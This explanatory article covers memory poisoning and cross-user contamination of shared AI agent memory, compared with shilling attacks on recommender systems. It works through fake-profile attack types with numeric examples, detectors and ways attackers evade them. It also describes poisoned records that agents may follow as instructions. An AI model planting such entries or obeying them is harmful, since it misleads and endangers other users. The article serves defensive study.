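# Cross-user contamination of shared agent memory, and what attacks on recommender systems teach about it

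## How one user's data changes another user's results

Cross-user contamination of shared agent memory happens when something one user leaves in an AI agent's memory makes the agent's work for another user worse. An agent is a language model that carries out tasks by using tools, for instance to query a database or edit files. Many agents keep notes between tasks, and some keep a single set for a whole team or customer base. This shared memory consists of text, records, code or lessons that the agent writes while serving one user and reads while serving another. Contamination can be unintentional, or a user can plant a misleading entry on purpose, which security researchers call memory poisoning.

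Recommender systems, which online shops and streaming services use to suggest products and films, had this problem before agents with shared memory did. They rely largely on data that customers supply, so fake accounts can bias their suggestions. Since the early 2000s, researchers have studied these attacks and how operators can respond. Whether their findings apply to agents depends on how each kind of system uses one person's data to produce another person's results.

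### Collaborative filtering

Collaborative filtering recommends items to a user based on the ratings or behaviour of other users. An influential early version, *GroupLens* (Resnick, Iacovou and colleagues, 1994), was built for the Usenet bulletin boards. Readers rated each article from 1 to 5, and the system used these ratings to predict how much other readers would like it. The predictions relied on the premise that people who agreed in the past will probably agree again.

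The nearest-neighbour method puts this premise into arithmetic. It begins with a similarity score between the user who wants a prediction, *a*, and every other user, *b*. The usual score is the Pearson correlation over the items *p* that both have rated:

$$\mathrm{sim}(a,b)=\frac{\sum_{p}(r_{a,p}-\bar r_a)(r_{b,p}-\bar r_b)}{\sqrt{\sum_{p}(r_{a,p}-\bar r_a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{p}(r_{b,p}-\bar r_b)^2}}$$

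Here $r_{a,p}$ is the rating that *a* gave to *p*, and $\bar r_a$ is *a*'s average. Subtracting the averages makes a harsh rater comparable with a generous one. The score runs from +1, for two people whose ratings rise and fall together, to −1 for exact opposites. The system then picks a set *N* of similar users who have rated the item, and adds to *a*'s own average a weighted average of how far each neighbour's rating departs from that neighbour's norm:

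$$\mathrm{pred}(a,p)=\bar r_a+\frac{\sum_{b\in N}\mathrm{sim}(a,b)\,(r_{b,p}-\bar r_b)}{\sum_{b\in N}\mathrm{sim}(a,b)}$$

Jannach, Zanker and colleagues (2010), in *Collaborative recommendation*, work through a small case, in which Alice has not yet seen Item 5.

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Item 5 | Similarity to Alice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 5 | 3 | 4 | 4 | ? | |
| User 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 0.85 |
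| User 2 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 0.70 |
| User 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 5 | 4 | 0.00 |
| User 4 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 1 | −0.79 |

Users 1 and 2 are the neighbours. Alice's average rating is 4, and Users 1 and 2 average 2.4 and 3.8 over all five items. The similarity scores use averages over only the first four items, because Alice has not rated the fifth. Her predicted rating for Item 5 is 4 + (0.85 × 0.6 + 0.70 × 1.2) / 1.55, or 4.87, so Item 5 goes on her list.

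Now suppose one more account joins, rates the first four items exactly as Alice did, and gives Item 5 a 1. Its similarity to Alice is a perfect 1 and its average rating is 3.4. With this third neighbour, the prediction drops to about 3.59, and Item 5 may well fall off the list. The result is the same whether the newcomer is a person who shares Alice's tastes but hates Item 5 or a competitor of the firm that makes it.

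Resnick and colleagues thought that readers had a reason to be honest, because anyone who entered dishonest ratings would get poor predictions. That reason doesn't apply to an account that exists only to supply ratings, and a single party can open many of those. Yan and Van Roy (2018), in *Manipulation Robustness of Collaborative Filtering Systems*, describe a vendor who creates several online identities and uses each to praise the vendor's own product and mark down the competition. Computer scientists call each of the many identities that a single party controls a Sybil. The full set of ratings that one fake account submits is its attack profile.

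Some recommenders use matrix factorisation instead of looking for neighbours. *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems* (Koren, Bell and Volinsky, 2009) reports that this method beat the classic nearest-neighbour methods in the Netflix Prize competition. It describes every user and every item by a list of perhaps 20 to 100 numbers. For films, one number might correspond roughly to comedy versus drama, though many have no obvious meaning. To predict a rating, the system multiplies the user's list by the item's list entry by entry and adds the results: $\hat r_{ui}=q_i^{T}p_u$, where $p_u$ describes the user and $q_i$ the item. The system starts from guesses and adjusts the numbers until its predictions come close to the ratings it already has, with a penalty on large values so that it does not merely memorise those ratings. Since everyone who rated a film helps to determine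 that film's numbers, a new rating can shift predictions for people who have little in common with the person who gave it. The effect is also harder to trace. An operator of a nearest-neighbour system can list the accounts behind Alice's 4.87, but a factorised model combines each account's contribution with all the others in the same numbers.

### Agents that write, read and act

A language model ordinarily carries nothing over from one session to the next. To make an agent remember, its developer stores material outside the model and feeds some of it back in later. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *No Attacker Needed*, reduce this to three operations. After serving user $u_t$, who made request $x_t$, received output $y_t$ and caused actions $a_t$, the agent *writes*, which turns the old state of the memory into a new one:

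$$S_{t+1}=W(S_t,u_t,x_t,y_t,a_t)$$

When a later user $u'$ makes a request $x'$, the agent *reads* from the current memory $S'$ and obtains a view of it, $z'=R(S',u',x')$. It then *acts* on the request and that view, producing an answer and perhaps further actions, $(y',a')=f(u',x',z')$. Contamination has to pass through all three steps of writing, reading and acting, so a bad entry has no effect if the agent never retrieves it or retrieves it but ignores it.

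GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, has a shared memory of this kind. *Building an agentic memory system for GitHub Copilot* (GitHub, 2026) gives the example of an agent that reviews an experienced developer's changes and notices the same version number in three files. The agent writes a record with four fields: a subject, a fact (the three numbers must match), citations to the three lines of code, and a reason. When another agent starts work on the same repository, the system adds the most recent records to that agent's prompt. The second agent checks the cited lines and, if a less experienced developer has updated only one of the files, points out the other two.

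Mistakes spread the same way. In an example from Yang and colleagues, a user of a hospital database asks for a count of last year's patients and explains that "last year" means the past twelve months. The agent stores the explanation and applies it to a later request from another user, who means the calendar year. This is benign contamination, since the first user meant no harm and was right in their own setting.

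### What users may have in common

The simplest shared memory is a bank of past records, from which the agent retrieves those relevant to the current request. Yang and colleagues studied one in EHRAgent, an agent that answers questions about clinical databases by writing code. Each record holds a question, the background knowledge used and the code that solved it, and the agent uses old records as worked examples for new questions. Copilot's memory is also a bank of records, but its records are statements about a codebase.

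Users may instead share a conversation. In MURMUR, the other system in the study by Yang and colleagues, an agent in a Slack workspace sees the full history of what everyone has said to it. The agent does not search that history for relevant entries, so it sees one colleague's remarks whenever it answers another, whatever the topic.

A third option is to share distilled lessons or skills. The agent, or a second model in the background, condenses many interactions into general advice and discards the originals. *AMEM4Rec* (2026) combines shared agent memory with collaborative filtering by summarizing patterns across many users' histories as text, which a language model then uses to rank items. Mozilla.ai's cq pools lessons from coding agents.

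Finally, an operator can train the model on users' feedback, so that users share the model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its behaviour. The survey *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) notes that the model can then use what it has learned without looking anything up, and may generalise from it. The survey also notes that once an experience has spread across the weights, an operator can hardly tell how far its effects reach, where they came from or how to delete them, and that passing feedback can become lasting behaviour. Matrix factorisation has the same weakness on a smaller scale.

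### Why operators share memory

An operator could avoid most of this by giving every user a separate memory, and some do so for part of the data. GitHub's documentation for Copilot Memory distinguishes facts about a repository, which are shared with everyone who has access to the memory there, from personal preferences, which stay with one user. GitHub introduced the personal preferences in May 2026, and *Copilot Memory supports user preferences for Pro, Pro+ users* (2026) says that they do not affect others working in the same repository. The repository facts are still shared because they are useful. In GitHub's live comparison, developers merged 90% of the coding agent's proposed changes when it had the memory and 83% when it did not. Neither group had a purely private memory, so the comparison measures the combined benefit of having a memory and sharing it.

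*Learning from Others, Acting for You* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, September 2026) measures how much sharing itself helps. Its system, ShareMem, gives each user a personal agent with two local stores, one for preferences and one for experience. After each session, a language model adds, replaces or removes entries in the local experience store. It is instructed to replace specifics with pointers, so "name variables in this style" would become "look up the user's naming style". Accepted edits then go to a second manager, which decides separately what to change in the shared pool. For a new task, the agent retrieves at most five entries from local and shared experience combined, giving priority to those from the same website or type of task. It retrieves preferences only from the current user's store, which it can query again during the task.

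The researchers compared ShareMem with an otherwise matched system that kept each user's experience local. They tested both on Mind2Web (choosing the right action on recorded web pages), VitaBench 2.0 (personal service tasks such as deliveries and travel) and MemoryCode (programming under instructions that change from session to session). The table shows the gain from sharing. For the first two benchmarks, the gain is in percentage points of steps or tasks completed, and for MemoryCode it is in points on a 100-point scale.

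| Model | Mind2Web | VitaBench 2.0 | MemoryCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.6-27B | +4.10 | +2.16 | +2.91 |
| DeepSeek v4-flash | +3.79 | +2.46 | +0.16 |
| Gemma 4-26B | +2.46 | +1.34 | +1.39 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | +2.35 | +1.25 | +0.94 |

Sharing helped modestly in every case, but the Mind2Web column overstates the benefit because Hu and colleagues divided the data among 20 simulated users so that the person facing a task on a website never had local experience of that site, while somebody else always did. When they gave users local experience of the same site for about half of the tasks, Qwen's gain fell from 4.10 points to 1.30. At 99%, it was −0.13, effectively zero. Sharing helps newcomers and helps with rare tasks, but a long-standing user with a settled routine gains little from it and still bears the risk of other people's mistakes.

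That risk appeared in the same experiments when Hu and colleagues replaced the human demonstrations behind the stored experience with the agent's own, less reliable attempts. ShareMem lost 5.90 points of step success, while the local system lost only 1.53. They warn against concluding that local memory is sturdier, because its entries came from other websites and were already less relevant to the task. But the comparison does indicate that the more relevant an entry is to another user's task, the more it can help or mislead that user.

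Companies are introducing shared agent memory despite the risks. Kerner (2026) reported in *Tencent's Team Memory shares AI agent memory across a team* on a test version that gives a team's agents common access to chat history, code and documents, and observed that a wrong fact in such a store harms the whole team. In December 2026, Dotson (2026) reported a similar move by Salesforce in *Salesforce gives AI agents identities of their own and a collective memory*.

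### Ratings and records

Recommender systems and shared agent memories both store contributions from many people in one pool and draw on it differently for each person. Some also divide the pool by context. GroupLens kept a separate table of ratings for each newsgroup because two people may agree about technical articles but disagree about jokes. Copilot confines each fact to its repository for a related reason, and ShareMem looks first for experience from the same site. The systems differ in who can contribute. Anyone with a pseudonym could rate articles in GroupLens, while Copilot stores facts only from the work of people with permission to change the code.

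The reading step differs between recommenders and shared agent memory in a way that matters for defence. A nearest-neighbour recommender gives User 1 more weight than User 3 because User 1 has agreed more with Alice in the past. ShareMem ranks entries by how well their text fits the task, and Copilot takes the most recent ones. Neither gives more weight to entries from contributors who have been right before.

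The two kinds of system differ more in what they store. A rating is a number between 1 and 5, so an operator can average it with other ratings and calculate the most that one account could change Alice's prediction. Memory entries can be paragraphs or programs, which have no obvious average. The agent also reads at most five entries from the pool, so a single entry can be a fifth or more of what it reads there.

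A rating is also an opinion, so no one can show that User 4 was wrong to give Item 5 a 1. An operator looking for dishonest ratings therefore has to rely on patterns across accounts. Many records in a shared memory, by contrast, are true or false. An agent can open the files and check whether three version numbers match, for example. This gives operators of shared memories a test that recommender operators lack, although it does not work for a record about what "last year" means.

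Despite that advantage, a record can do more direct harm than a false rating. A false rating can at worst put a bad suggestion in front of a person, who may ignore it. A record enters the prompt next to the user's own request, and the agent may follow it as an instruction or run the code it contains. Labeling records does not reliably prevent this. In one variant of their system, Hu and colleagues let agents see other users' preferences, marked with their source and described as hints without authority. They told the agent which user it was serving and instructed it not to apply anyone else's values. When they audited the failures, they still found agents applying other users' values.

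## Fake rating profiles, 2002 to 2006

On 6 December 2002, Amazon's page for *Six Steps to Spiritual Revival*, by the American televangelist Pat Robertson, listed a sex manual for men among the other titles that shoppers had looked at. Amazon compiled the list automatically from what visitors browsed and bought, according to a CNET story reposted in Neowin's *Amazon gets naughty!* Amazon removed the link the same day. Christianity Today's *Seeking not to offend, Bush's holiday season doesn't leave anyone out* (2002) reported a company spokeswoman as saying that the pairing did not come from hundreds of customers visiting both pages while they shopped. In other words, somebody had tampered with the recommendations. Yan and Van Roy note that the motive may not have been commercial, but the incident showed that outsiders could change what a major shop recommended.

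O'Mahony, Hurley and Silvestre (2002) had raised the problem three months earlier at a conference in Limerick. In *Towards Robust Collaborative Filtering*, they pointed out that comparisons of recommendation algorithms had left out an important measure. They called it robustness, meaning the ability to make good predictions when some of the data is wrong.

The same group, joined by Kushmerick, published a mathematical analysis in 2004. As Yan and Van Roy summarise it, the analysis covered a nearest-neighbour system that predicts a user's rating by majority vote among the neighbours. The group assumed that a very large number of users had all rated every product, and that attackers rated as honest users would on everything except one product. From this they derived a limit on how wrong the prediction for that product could become, given the attackers' share of the ratings. Real customers rate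 far fewer products. In the film data behind the experiments described below, the average user had rated about 4% to 6% of the films.

### The parts of an attack profile

Researchers soon called these manipulations profile injection attacks, or shilling attacks, after the shills who pose as satisfied customers. Burke, Mobasher and colleagues at DePaul University began to catalogue them in *Identifying Attack Models for Secure Recommendation* (2005), which distinguishes attacks by how the attacker fills in each fake account's ratings.

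An attack profile has up to four parts. The *target item* is what the attacker wants to promote or suppress. A push attack gives it the highest possible rating, and a nuke attack gives it the lowest. The *selected items* are a small set that the attacker picks for a specific reason, such as that many people have rated them. The *filler items*, usually chosen at random, give the system more ratings to compare with those of real users. The profile leaves all other items *unrated*. Filler size is the percentage of items that the profile rates, and attack size is the number of fake accounts as a percentage of genuine ones.

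Mobasher, Burke and colleagues, in *Effective Attack Models for Shilling Item-Based Collaborative Filtering Systems* (2005), divide the attacker's costs into two. Knowledge cost is the effort of learning about the system and its users. Execution cost is the effort of creating the accounts and entering the ratings. The four best-known attacks trade one against the other. In their push versions, they work as follows:

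| Attack | Selected items | Ratings of filler items | Knowledge needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | None | Random, around the average of all ratings in the system | That one average |
| Average | None | Random, around each item's own average | The average for every filler item |
| Bandwagon | A few best-sellers, with top ratings | As in the random attack | Which items are popular |
| Segment | A few favourites of one audience, with top ratings | The lowest possible | What that audience likes |

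The random attack requires almost no knowledge, since an outsider can estimate the overall average rating by watching a few people use the system. But Williams, Bhaumik and colleagues report in *Evaluation of Profile Injection Attacks In Collaborative Recommender Systems* (2006) that each fake account usually has to rate every item in the database for the attack to work, and even then it is much weaker than the average attack.

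In the average attack, by contrast, the attacker has to look up each filler item's average rating, but a small set of fillers is enough, which reduces both the research and the typing. These averages are also often public. Lam and Riedl (2004), who introduced both attacks in *Shilling Recommender Systems for Fun and Profit*, point out that many recommenders display them and that the Internet Movie Database publishes them for films.

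Hiding the averages is a poor defence because attackers can use the bandwagon attack, which relies on best-sellers instead. A few best-sellers attract most of the ratings in any shop, so an account that rates them will share rated items with almost every user. Anyone can identify the best-sellers without consulting the recommender. Williams and colleagues found this attack nearly as effective as the average attack against systems that compare users. O'Mahony, Hurley and Silvestre (2005), in *Recommender Systems*, likewise concluded that attackers could succeed with little knowledge of the ratings.

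The segment attack targets one audience. In an example from Mobasher and colleagues, Eve has written a fantasy book for children and would rather reach Harry Potter fans than readers of gardening books. Her fake accounts therefore give the highest rating to her own book and to a few others that fantasy readers already love.

### Two fake accounts in a small bookshop

A bookshop with five customers shows how the average attack works. Maya has not read Eve's book, and the other four customers disliked it. Eve opens two accounts and uses them to rate the four other books close to their averages, which are 3.8 and 3.2 for the fantasy titles and 2.6 and 2.4 for the gardening titles.

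| | Fantasy 1 | Fantasy 2 | Gardening 1 | Gardening 2 | Eve's book | Similarity to Maya |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maya | 5 | 4 | 2 | 1 | ? | |
| Ben | 4 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0.90 |
| Chloe | 5 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.89 |
| Dan | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 2 | −1.00 |
| Ella | 4 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 0.00 |
| Fake 1 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 0.89 |
| Fake 2 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 0.95 |

Suppose the shop uses the nearest-neighbour method and counts everyone with a positive similarity as a neighbour. Before the attack, Maya's neighbours are Ben and Chloe. Maya's average is 3. Ben rated Eve's book 0.8 below his own average and Chloe rated it 1.6 below hers, so the prediction is

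$$3+\frac{0.90\times(-0.8)+0.89\times(-1.6)}{0.90+0.89}=1.80$$

The fake accounts rated the book 1.6 and 1.8 above their averages. With them in the calculation, the prediction becomes

$$3+\frac{0.90\times(-0.8)+0.89\times(-1.6)+0.89\times1.6+0.95\times1.8}{0.90+0.89+0.89+0.95}=3.27$$

Eve knew nothing about Maya in particular. The average ratings were enough because Maya, like most people, tends to prefer the books that others prefer. If the two accounts had instead given the fantasy books a 2 and a 3 and the gardening books a 4 each, their similarity to Maya would have been negative. The system would then have ignored them, however highly they rated Eve's book, and the prediction would have stayed at 1.80.

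### Prediction shift and hit ratio

The rise from 1.80 to 3.27 is a prediction shift of 1.47. For user $u$ and item $i$, the shift is the prediction after the attack minus the prediction before it, and researchers average it over the users and target items in a test:

$$\Delta_{u,i}=p'_{u,i}-p_{u,i}$$

A large shift does not guarantee a sale. At 3.27, Eve's book may still rank below several others that Maya has not read, in which case the shop won't show it. For this reason Mobasher and colleagues also report the hit ratio, the share of users whose list of top $N$ recommendations includes the target:

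$$\mathrm{HitRatio}_i=\frac{1}{|U|}\sum_{u\in U}H_{u,i}$$

Here $H_{u,i}$ is 1 if item $i$ is on user $u$'s list and 0 otherwise. Lam and Riedl used a closely related measure, the expected number of target items in a user's top 40. They chose 40 because half of all recommendation searches on MovieLens, the film site their University of Minnesota group ran, ended within the first 40 titles.

### Lam and Riedl's experiment

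Lam and Riedl added 25, 50 or 100 fake accounts, or "bots", to a MovieLens dataset of about a million ratings of 3,404 films by 7,463 users. The largest attack increased the number of accounts by only 1.3%. Each bot gave the top or bottom rating to 22 target films and rated the other films according to either the random or the average rule. The targets ranged from an unreleased film with no ratings to a hit with 2,654. Lam and Riedl tested each combination of rule, target rating and number of bots against two kinds of recommender, which made 24 experiments.

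One recommender was user-based, like the one in the bookshop. The other was item-based, which means that it compares items with each other instead of comparing users. Two films are similar if the same people tend to rate both above, or both below, their own averages:

$$\mathrm{sim}(i,j)=\frac{\sum_{u}(r_{u,i}-\bar r_u)(r_{u,j}-\bar r_u)}{\sqrt{\sum_{u}(r_{u,i}-\bar r_u)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{u}(r_{u,j}-\bar r_u)^2}}$$

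To predict a user's rating of a film, the system finds the most similar films that the user has already rated and averages the user's own ratings of them, with more weight on the more similar ones:

$$\mathrm{pred}(u,i)=\frac{\sum_{j}\mathrm{sim}(i,j)\,r_{u,j}}{\sum_{j}\mathrm{sim}(i,j)}$$

The table gives the results of the push attacks, with the last two columns calculated from the percentage changes that Lam and Riedl report. Before any attack, users' top-40 lists contained an average of 0.57 target films in the user-based system and 0.24 in the item-based one.

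| Attack | Bots | Prediction shift, user-based | Prediction shift, item-based | Targets in top 40, user-based | Targets in top 40, item-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 25 | 0.50 | 0.03 | 4.6 | 0.6 |
| Random | 100 | 0.83 | 0.07 | 10.0 | 0.8 |
| Average | 25 | 1.03 | 0.36 | 7.9 | 0.6 |
| Average | 100 | 1.30 | 0.47 | 11.5 | 0.5 |

In the user-based system, 100 average bots placed more than half of the 22 target films in the typical user's top 40. Increasing the number of bots from 25 to 100 raised the prediction shift by only about a quarter. The item-based system was much more resistant, and no push attack got even one target film onto the average list.

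Nuke attacks with 100 average bots reduced the targets' appearances by 75% in the user-based system and 71% in the item-based one. Nuke attacks with random bots slightly raised the targets' predicted ratings in the item-based system instead of lowering them, and Lam and Riedl could not explain why.

They also tested whether the user-based system was weak because it consulted only 20 neighbours, which might let bots crowd out real people. Raising the number to 500 made little difference and, if anything, helped the attackers.

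In the user-based system, the fewer ratings a film had, the more an average push attack increased its appearances in the top 40. Popularity accounted for 87% of the variation between films. This matters because new products have few ratings and are the ones sellers most want to promote. Lam and Riedl suggested that operators get a new item's first ratings from professional critics or trusted volunteers. They had expected films to be easier to manipulate when existing raters disagreed, but disagreement had no consistent effect.

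All of these attacks were simulated. Lam and Riedl did the study partly because a long-standing MovieLens user was convinced that people were shilling new films on the site. They searched hard for evidence of this and found none. The lack of evidence is only mildly reassuring, because the simulated attacks never raised the system's average error by more than 0.023 of a point, a change an operator could easily miss.

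### How the segment attack reached item-based systems

Lam and Riedl advised operators to prefer item-based recommenders, which are harder to manipulate because an attacker can write a whole user profile but only part of an item's. A fake account that closely matches Maya immediately becomes one of Maya's nearest neighbours. But the similarity between two films depends on everyone who has rated both, and the attacker cannot change real users' ratings.

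The average attack also adds the wrong kind of data. Burke and colleagues explain that its fake accounts all give any one item nearly the same rating, so the ratings do little to make the target resemble a victim's favourites. They reasoned that an attacker should instead rate the target the same way as the items the victim likes and differently from the rest. This attack first required knowing each victim's favourite items. Mobasher and colleagues made it practical by substituting the favourites of an audience, which anybody can guess.

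Suppose the bookshop's system is item-based and ignores negative similarities. Before the attack, the only book with a positive similarity to Eve's is Gardening 2, at 0.34. Maya gave that book a 1, so the system predicts that she would give Eve's book a 1 too. With the two fake profiles from the average attack in the data, none of the four other books has a positive similarity to Eve's, so the system has no basis for recommending it.

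Now replace them with two segment profiles, each of which gives a 5 to both fantasy books and to Eve's, and a 1 to both gardening books. The similarity of Eve's book to Fantasy 1 rises from −0.51 to 0.14, and to Fantasy 2 from −0.35 to 0.33. Its similarity to Gardening 2 becomes negative. Maya gave the fantasy books a 5 and a 4, so the prediction for Eve's book becomes

$$\frac{0.14\times5+0.33\times4}{0.14+0.33}\approx4.3$$

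The fake accounts' low ratings of the gardening books matter as much as their high ratings. If the accounts gave every book a 5, each rating would equal the account's average and add nothing to the similarity between any two books.

Mobasher and colleagues tested the attack on a smaller MovieLens dataset, with 943 users and 1,682 films. They chose five well-known horror films (*Alien*, *Psycho*, *The Shining*, *Jaws* and *The Birds*) and defined the segment as everyone who had given a 4 or 5 to at least three of them. The fake accounts gave top ratings to some of these films and to the target, and the lowest rating to the fillers. The attack affected the horror fans much more than users in general. It changed the ratings predicted for the fans more than the average attack did, although it required less knowledge. Users who liked only two of the five films were still strongly affected. An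 attack based on Harrison Ford's films confirmed the result.

Williams and colleagues found that an attack size of 1%, or about ten accounts, shifted the item-based system's predictions for horror fans by about 0.6 points. The average rating in the data was 3.6, so an average film would need a shift of 1.4 to reach the top of the scale. A shift of 0.6 could still be enough for a film that the fans were already likely to enjoy, which is the kind a seller would push to them. The user-based system did worse under the same attack. An item-based system was therefore still a sensible choice, but it was no longer enough on its own, because attackers could reach the customers they most wanted with about ten accounts and a list of famous films.

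### Why attackers needed many accounts that resembled real users

All of these attacks required many accounts. The effect of fake ratings depends on how many genuine users there are, so researchers state attack sizes as percentages. If the same percentages held for a shop with a million customers, a 1% attack would take 10,000 accounts. A program can fill in the ratings, but the operator can make each account harder to set up. Lam and Riedl mention CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep out automated visitors, and Mobasher and colleagues mention limits on how quickly an account can build up a profile. According to *Dependable Filtering*, a later paper on robust recommenders, studies from this period usually assumed that attackers could not create unlimited identities. If an operator cannot enforce that limit, a low success rate for a 1% attack is weak evidence of safety, because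 the attacker can mount a 20% attack instead.

Each fake account also had to resemble the users it was meant to influence. The user-based system that Lam and Riedl attacked ignored anyone whose similarity to the user was below 0.1, and it reduced the similarity of any two users who had rated fewer than 50 films in common. With ten films in common, only a fifth of the similarity counted, so their bots rated every film in the database. An item-based system does not compare users, but fake accounts still had to rate the items their victims liked, or the target would not appear next to those items.

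ShareMem and Copilot do not have this second requirement, because they select entries by relevance or date, whether or not the contributor has anything in common with the recipient. An attacker has to anticipate the next user's request instead, which may be easier than imitating that user's tastes.

The two requirements together helped operators of recommender systems detect attacks. An attacker can make fake profiles less conspicuous by making them less biased, but Williams and colleagues point out that each profile then has less influence. The attacker needs more profiles to achieve the same effect, and a sudden increase in new accounts is easy to notice.

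## Detecting fake profiles and evading detection, 2005 to today

To remove fake accounts, an operator has to classify every account as genuine or fake. Researchers judge a detector by three numbers. Recall is the share of fake accounts it catches, the false alarm rate is the share of genuine accounts it flags, and precision is the share of flagged accounts that are fake.

An unusual opinion does not prove that a profile is fake. In 2008, videogame fans flooded the page for the game *Spore* to protest against its copy protection. Burke, O'Mahony and Hurley (2015), in *Robust Collaborative Recommendation*, do not count these fans as attackers because they were presumably real people. Researchers have looked for signs of fake accounts in single profiles, in similarities between profiles, and in what groups of accounts do together.

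### Scoring one account at a time

Chirita, Nejdl and Zamfir published the earliest detection algorithm in 2005. Its best-known measure is rating deviation from mean agreement (RDMA):

$$\mathrm{RDMA}(u)=\frac{1}{|I_u|}\sum_{i\in I_u}\frac{|r_{u,i}-\bar r_i|}{|U_i|}$$

Here $I_u$ is the set of items that account $u$ has rated, $\bar r_i$ is the average rating of item $i$, and $|U_i|$ is the number of ratings that item $i$ has. For each item, the operator divides the distance between the account's rating and the average by the item's number of ratings, then averages the results across items. This gives more weight to items with few ratings, so a one-point difference on a film with 12 ratings counts 100 times as much as on a film with 1,200. The weighting helps detect fake profiles because new products are the most likely targets.

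RDMA does badly in the five-customer bookshop from the previous section. Eve's two fake accounts have the lowest scores in the shop, just under 0.10 each, while Dan, a real customer with unusual tastes, has the highest, 0.27. The fake accounts score low partly because they rated four of the five books close to the books' averages. Their two 5s for Eve's book also raised its average from 2 to 3, which made those 5s look less extreme. An attack that is large relative to the number of genuine ratings can partly conceal the fake accounts by shifting the averages.

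Mean variance is the mean squared distance between an account's filler ratings and those items' average ratings. A very low value suggests an average attack. For the four books other than Eve's, it is 0.08 and 0.11 for the fake accounts and at least 0.79 for every real customer. To calculate it, the operator has to guess which item is the target and leave it out.

Chirita's group also used similarity to top neighbours, or DegSim, which is the average correlation between an account and the *k* accounts most like it:

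$$\mathrm{DegSim}(u)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{v=1}^{k}\mathrm{sim}(u,v)$$

Researchers disagree about whether high or low similarity to other users is suspicious. According to Burke, O'Mahony and Hurley, the original algorithm was based on the assumption that fake profiles are unusually similar to their neighbours. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2015), in *Shilling Attacks Detection in Recommender Systems Based on Target Item Analysis*, expect very low similarity because attackers choose their filler items at random. Both could be right about different attacks. A fake account that rates everything near the average resembles almost everybody, while one that rates a few random films may share little with anyone. If so, the operator needs to know the type of attack before interpreting the similarity score.

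Profile length is a simpler clue. Lam and Riedl's bots rated every film in the database, which almost no real user would do. So Burke's group added a feature for unusual length, according to *Item Anomaly Detection Based on Dynamic Partition for Time Series*. An attacker can evade this check by rating fewer items.

Later detectors combined several measures because no single one is reliable. The operator computes features for each account and trains a classifier on accounts already labelled genuine or fake. Burke, O'Mahony and Hurley report a comparison of three standard classifiers on a 1% average attack. A decision tree and a support vector machine, which draws a boundary between the two classes, caught nearly all the fake accounts. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels an account according to the nine most similar examples, made fewer false alarms. The support vector machine had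 the best balance between detection and false alarms, and when it was used, attacks smaller than 10% produced no prediction shift. Deleting the flagged accounts increased the recommender's average error by less than 0.05 on the five-point scale.

### Accounts that resemble one another too closely

Labelled examples are scarce. Mehta (2007), in *Unsupervised Shilling Detection for Collaborative Filtering*, objected that existing detectors needed a lot of training data and still had low precision, and proposed methods that need no labels. These methods make use of the fact that an attacker's program fills in every account by the same rule. In the bookshop, the two fake accounts have a correlation of 0.94 over all five books. The highest correlation between real customers who rated all five is 0.69, for Ben and Chloe.

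Mehta's best-known method uses principal component analysis, a standard way to summarise many variables by a few combinations (the components) that capture most of the variation. It works as follows:

1. Treat each account as a variable, put the ratings on a common scale, and compute the covariance between every pair of accounts.
2. Find the few leading components $x_1,\dots,x_K$ of the resulting table. Each gives every account a coefficient, which is large if the account contributes much to that component.
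3. Score each account by its total contribution, $d(u)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}x_k(u)^2$.
4. Flag the accounts with the lowest scores.

The analysis could drop the flagged accounts with little loss, because they add almost nothing that other accounts do not already supply. Covariance matters as well as correlation. Fake profiles correlate strongly with one another, but *A novel clustered-based detection method for shilling attack in private environments* notes that their covariances are minimal. Their ratings all lie near the average and so vary little, which keeps the covariances small.

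The method did very well in tests on a 10% average attack and on a mix of random, average and bandwagon profiles. However, the experimenters told it exactly how many accounts to flag, which no operator under attack would know. *Unsupervised strategies for shilling detection and robust collaborative filtering* (Mehta and Nejdl, 2009) also presents an alternative that sorts accounts into clusters and removes the tightest one, but it removed the wrong cluster in about a fifth of cases. Principal component analysis also cannot handle blanks, and most of a real rating table is blank.

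*Advancing Recommender Systems by mitigating Shilling attacks* (2024) describes a simpler descendant, which flags any profile whose correlation with more than a set number of others exceeds a high threshold. The paper argues that attackers could avoid detection by giving the same filler items different ratings, but that this would take more effort. A program can vary the ratings easily, though. The main risk for the attacker is losing influence if the varied profiles no longer match the intended victims.

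### Groups with a common target or a common moment

An attacker's accounts have to rate the target item, however well their filler ratings are disguised. Zhou and colleagues use this to correct the mistakes of single-account scores. They collect a pool of suspects using RDMA and DegSim, then count how many suspects gave each item the highest possible rating (or the lowest, for a nuke attack). If the item with the most such ratings has more than six, they treat it as a target, mark every suspect who gave it that rating as an attacker, and repeat with the remaining suspects. They chose six as a cautious threshold because they reasoned that an attack needs more than 20 accounts to have much effect. In their worked example, the method also marks one genuine user as an attacker because that user gave the target a 5.

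UnRAP, another detector in this family, ranks accounts by how poorly simple averages explain their ratings. It examines the ten highest-ranked accounts and treats the item on which their ratings deviate most as the likely target. It then moves a window of ten accounts down the ranking until their deviations on that item add up to zero. Every account the window passes becomes a suspect, except those that did not rate the item or whose ratings of it deviate in the opposite direction.

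An operator can also wait until somebody needs a prediction and check only the neighbours who would contribute to it. Burke, O'Mahony and Hurley describe a scheme that divides these neighbours into two clusters and compares their average ratings of the item. If the averages are far apart, the scheme discards the cluster whose ratings vary less, assuming that attackers all give the item nearly the same rating.

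Other detectors divide an item's rating history into intervals and look for abrupt changes, such as a sudden run of high ratings. *Detection of Abnormal Item Based on Time Intervals for Recommender Systems* is an early example from 2014. According to *Attack Detection Using Item Vector Shift in Matrix Factorisation Recommenders* (2023), these methods rely on the attacker adding all the profiles within a short time, and their results depend on the length of the interval. An attacker who adds a few accounts a week may never produce an abrupt change.

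### Detection rates by type and size of attack

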